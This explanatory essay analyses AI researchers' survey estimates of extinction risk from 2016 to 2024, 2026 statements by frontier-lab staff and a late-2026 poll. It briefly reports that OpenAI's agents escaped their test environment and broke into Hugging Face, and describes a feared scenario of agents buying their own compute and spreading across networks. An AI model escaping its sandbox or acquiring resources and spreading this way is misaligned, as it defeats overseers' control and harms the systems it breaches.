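
Researchers revised their dates for HLMI, but on the whole their beliefs about what would happen afterwards, which also bear on the danger, hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up explosively within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance that it would within thirty.

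Researchers' views of the public's fears also changed little. In 2023, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", down from 59% the year before. They answered confidentially, just after the field's best-known figures had voiced those concerns. Respondents who thought the public misunderstood the research could still have had their own reasons to worry. But if the profession had been full of people relieved that someone had finally spoken up, fewer would presumably have given this answer.

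### The round of December 2024

Grace's team ran the survey a fourth time in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table compares the results with those of two earlier rounds. The rows on extinction come from the general question about "future AI advances", which the organisers have asked since 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
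|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Even chance of HLMI by | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance of full automation of labour by | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, mean | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 69% | 70% | 72% |

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but answers changed less than that suggests. In 2023, 47% of those who answered this question had already put 10% or more. Few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so a few people in every hundred changing their answers could double the median. The mean rose by only two percentage points.

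Portfolio also reports that 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment. That figure combines the three versions of the extinction question. The comparable figure for 2023 is about 47%, so the share rose by about four points. The mean across the three versions rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. The 38% figure for 2023 is not comparable because it comes from the long-run impact question.

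A change of that size could come from who replied, because the response rate fell by a third between the two rounds. Among 100 people like those who answered in 2023, 47 would have given at least 10% and 53 would have given less. If only 67 of them had answered in 2024, 34 from the first group and 33 from the second, the share giving at least 10% would have risen to 51% without anyone changing their mind. This would require 72% of the more worried people to keep answering and 62% of the less worried, which is not a big difference. There is no evidence that this happened, but no one can rule it out when nine in ten people did not answer the survey.

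Confidential concern had stayed level in a year when extinction was in the headlines. The slight rise in December 2024, if real, came when the subject was getting less attention. A Bloomberg article from September 2026, relayed by the Greek site Insider.gr, recalls that for most of the previous two years the people predicting catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument, while attention went to AI's economic promise and economic dangers.

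This is evidence against the idea that the answers merely echo the news. It also offers little support for a simple version of the distance view. HLMI being five years closer should not by itself have raised the answers to a question without a deadline, unless respondents thought an early arrival more dangerous. They may also have become less sure that anyone could control such systems. Kuran's theory allows private concern to grow without showing in public, but it does not explain why it grows.

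The survey rounds do not show how individuals' views changed, because the organisers surveyed different people each time. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half had started in 2018 or later and could hardly have been conference authors in 2016. The average answer could therefore change as newcomers joined the field, even if no one changed their opinion.

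According to Portfolio, the team also thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, the few firms that build the most advanced systems. Those firms publish less and less at the six venues where the survey gets its names, and their employees gave most of the public warnings of 2026. If these employees are more worried than other researchers, the ESPAI has been losing some of its most worried respondents just as they began to speak publicly, and the true rise in concern would be larger than the table shows.

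### What a signature measured in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signers, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ask the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The statement does not mention extinction, so strictly speaking it is not quite a public warning of extinction risk, but it comes much closer than anything that so many people inside the industry had signed before ChatGPT.

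The signers who explained their decision gave different reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had the same aim. Another signer, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI the speed of progress kept surprising her, however often she updated her predictions. Hers is the reason one would expect on the distance view. Laura Weidinger wrote about governance, the public interest and introducing AI deliberately.

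None of the three gave a probability of disaster. Schulman's reason would be sound even for someone who thought the risk small, since a tool for slowing down does little harm if nobody needs it. So the signatures, like those on the 2015 open letter, are poor evidence of how frightened anyone was, and the same caution applies to the 2023 letters.

### Laboratory staff in September 2026

The individual statements that followed were much blunter. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). NDTV quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

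Coxon was describing his colleagues' beliefs as well as his own. The suppression view had lacked this kind of testimony, from someone who had worked beside the researchers in question and whose job was not AI safety. But he was also explaining why he had quit, which gave him a reason to remember the colleagues who agreed with him. And the belief that AI "could" kill us all is compatible with a probability of 2% or 60%.

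Within days, Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly endorsed Coxon's concern and said he personally put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes his estimate and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

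Others described the risk without giving a figure. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that a real loss of control was entirely possible if nobody acted. Ball had in mind AI agents that earn their own money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

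The sequence resembles the row of ten researchers in which one person speaks and the next follows. Nobody arrives at an estimate of 50% or 70% in a week, so some of these people must have held high estimates before they announced them, and Coxon's resignation may have made it easier to speak. But the summer had also been alarming. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, a few days before Coxon resigned. People who get the same bad news may speak up at about the same time even if none of them was waiting for the others.

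Hubinger is also a poor example of somebody who revealed a hidden concern, because Anthropic employs him to lead work on keeping AI systems aligned with what people want, and anyone could have guessed that he thought the problem was serious. His statement matters more as evidence about the risks of speaking publicly. While still in his job, he told the public that his industry had more than one chance in ten of killing everyone within ten years, which no senior employee in machine learning had done as of 2016.

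Almost half of the ESPAI respondents in 2022 had already put the risk at 10% or more. When Hubinger gave a similar figure under his own name, CBS, the BBC and the Guardian all carried it, according to SmarterArticles. His estimate had a deadline, which makes it a much stronger claim, and he worked for a company that was building the systems. Still, the reaction suggests that confidential estimates, however often campaigners cited them, had never made as strong an impression as one named person could.

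### How far laboratory staff speak for conference authors

Hubinger's deadline is another reason not to treat him as a conference author who had finally spoken out. His estimate covers only the years before about 2036. An author who answered 10% in December 2024 gave no date, and in that round's aggregate forecast the chance of HLMI did not reach 50% until 2042. A broader group of experts was less pessimistic than Hubinger. NDTV reports that more than 270 of them, in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gave a 10% chance of a far smaller catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if AI companies introduced no further safeguards.

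Laboratory staff and academics also seem to differ in outlook. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger describe interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that progress would become explosive. The most common worries were about the concentration of power and progress speeding up out of public view.

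Most respondents to the 2016 survey were academics, and many worked on problems that had little to do with building the most capable systems. Even the industry researchers among them had not seen GPT-4, let alone Astra. The statements of 2026 rest on evidence that did not exist when the conference authors were silent, and none of the speakers was describing what he had believed in 2018. The statements therefore do not show that researchers were suppressing those views in 2016.

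The statements show that at least some machine learning researchers held very high estimates and told colleagues or the public only after somebody else had spoken out first. That makes it more believable that a few of the conference authors who wrote 50% in 2022 were in the same position. The statements are much weaker evidence that the larger number who wrote 5% or 10% were also holding back. Their figures hardly changed when speaking became safe, and few of them seem to have become campaigners.

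### A poll after the warnings

The ESPAI's latest answers date from before all of this, and the only poll of researchers' views from late 2026 is much smaller. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is very probably the survey that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October, a month after Coxon's resignation. Playtech's Romanian account of the Cybernews survey, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that it covered 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 39.2% wanted frontier development slowed and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, a total of 54.9%, while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

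Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the true share among similar researchers could be anywhere from about 45% to 65% with a sample of that size. Playtech gives no response rate, and the respondents had published anything from peer-reviewed articles to preprints, so they are a less strictly defined group than the conference authors. They also answered during a nine-day period that came right after a month of warnings.

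The closest ESPAI question is about which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic. In 2023, 35% chose a slower pace, and in 2024, 34% did, although the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. An increase from about a third to more than half would be a large change of opinion in under two years. Part of the difference probably comes from the wording, since someone may think AI should slow down without expecting to feel more optimistic if it did. The rest may be a real response to the events of the summer, or a result of who chose to take part. The two surveys are not enough to separate these explanations.

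About one in ten of the poll's respondents expected AI's long-term impact on humanity to be extremely negative, and nearly half expected it to be good. The first figure is close to the 9% of conference authors who in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least an even chance. Asked for the biggest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of the poll's respondents named people misusing AI, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and 20.4% named systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend.
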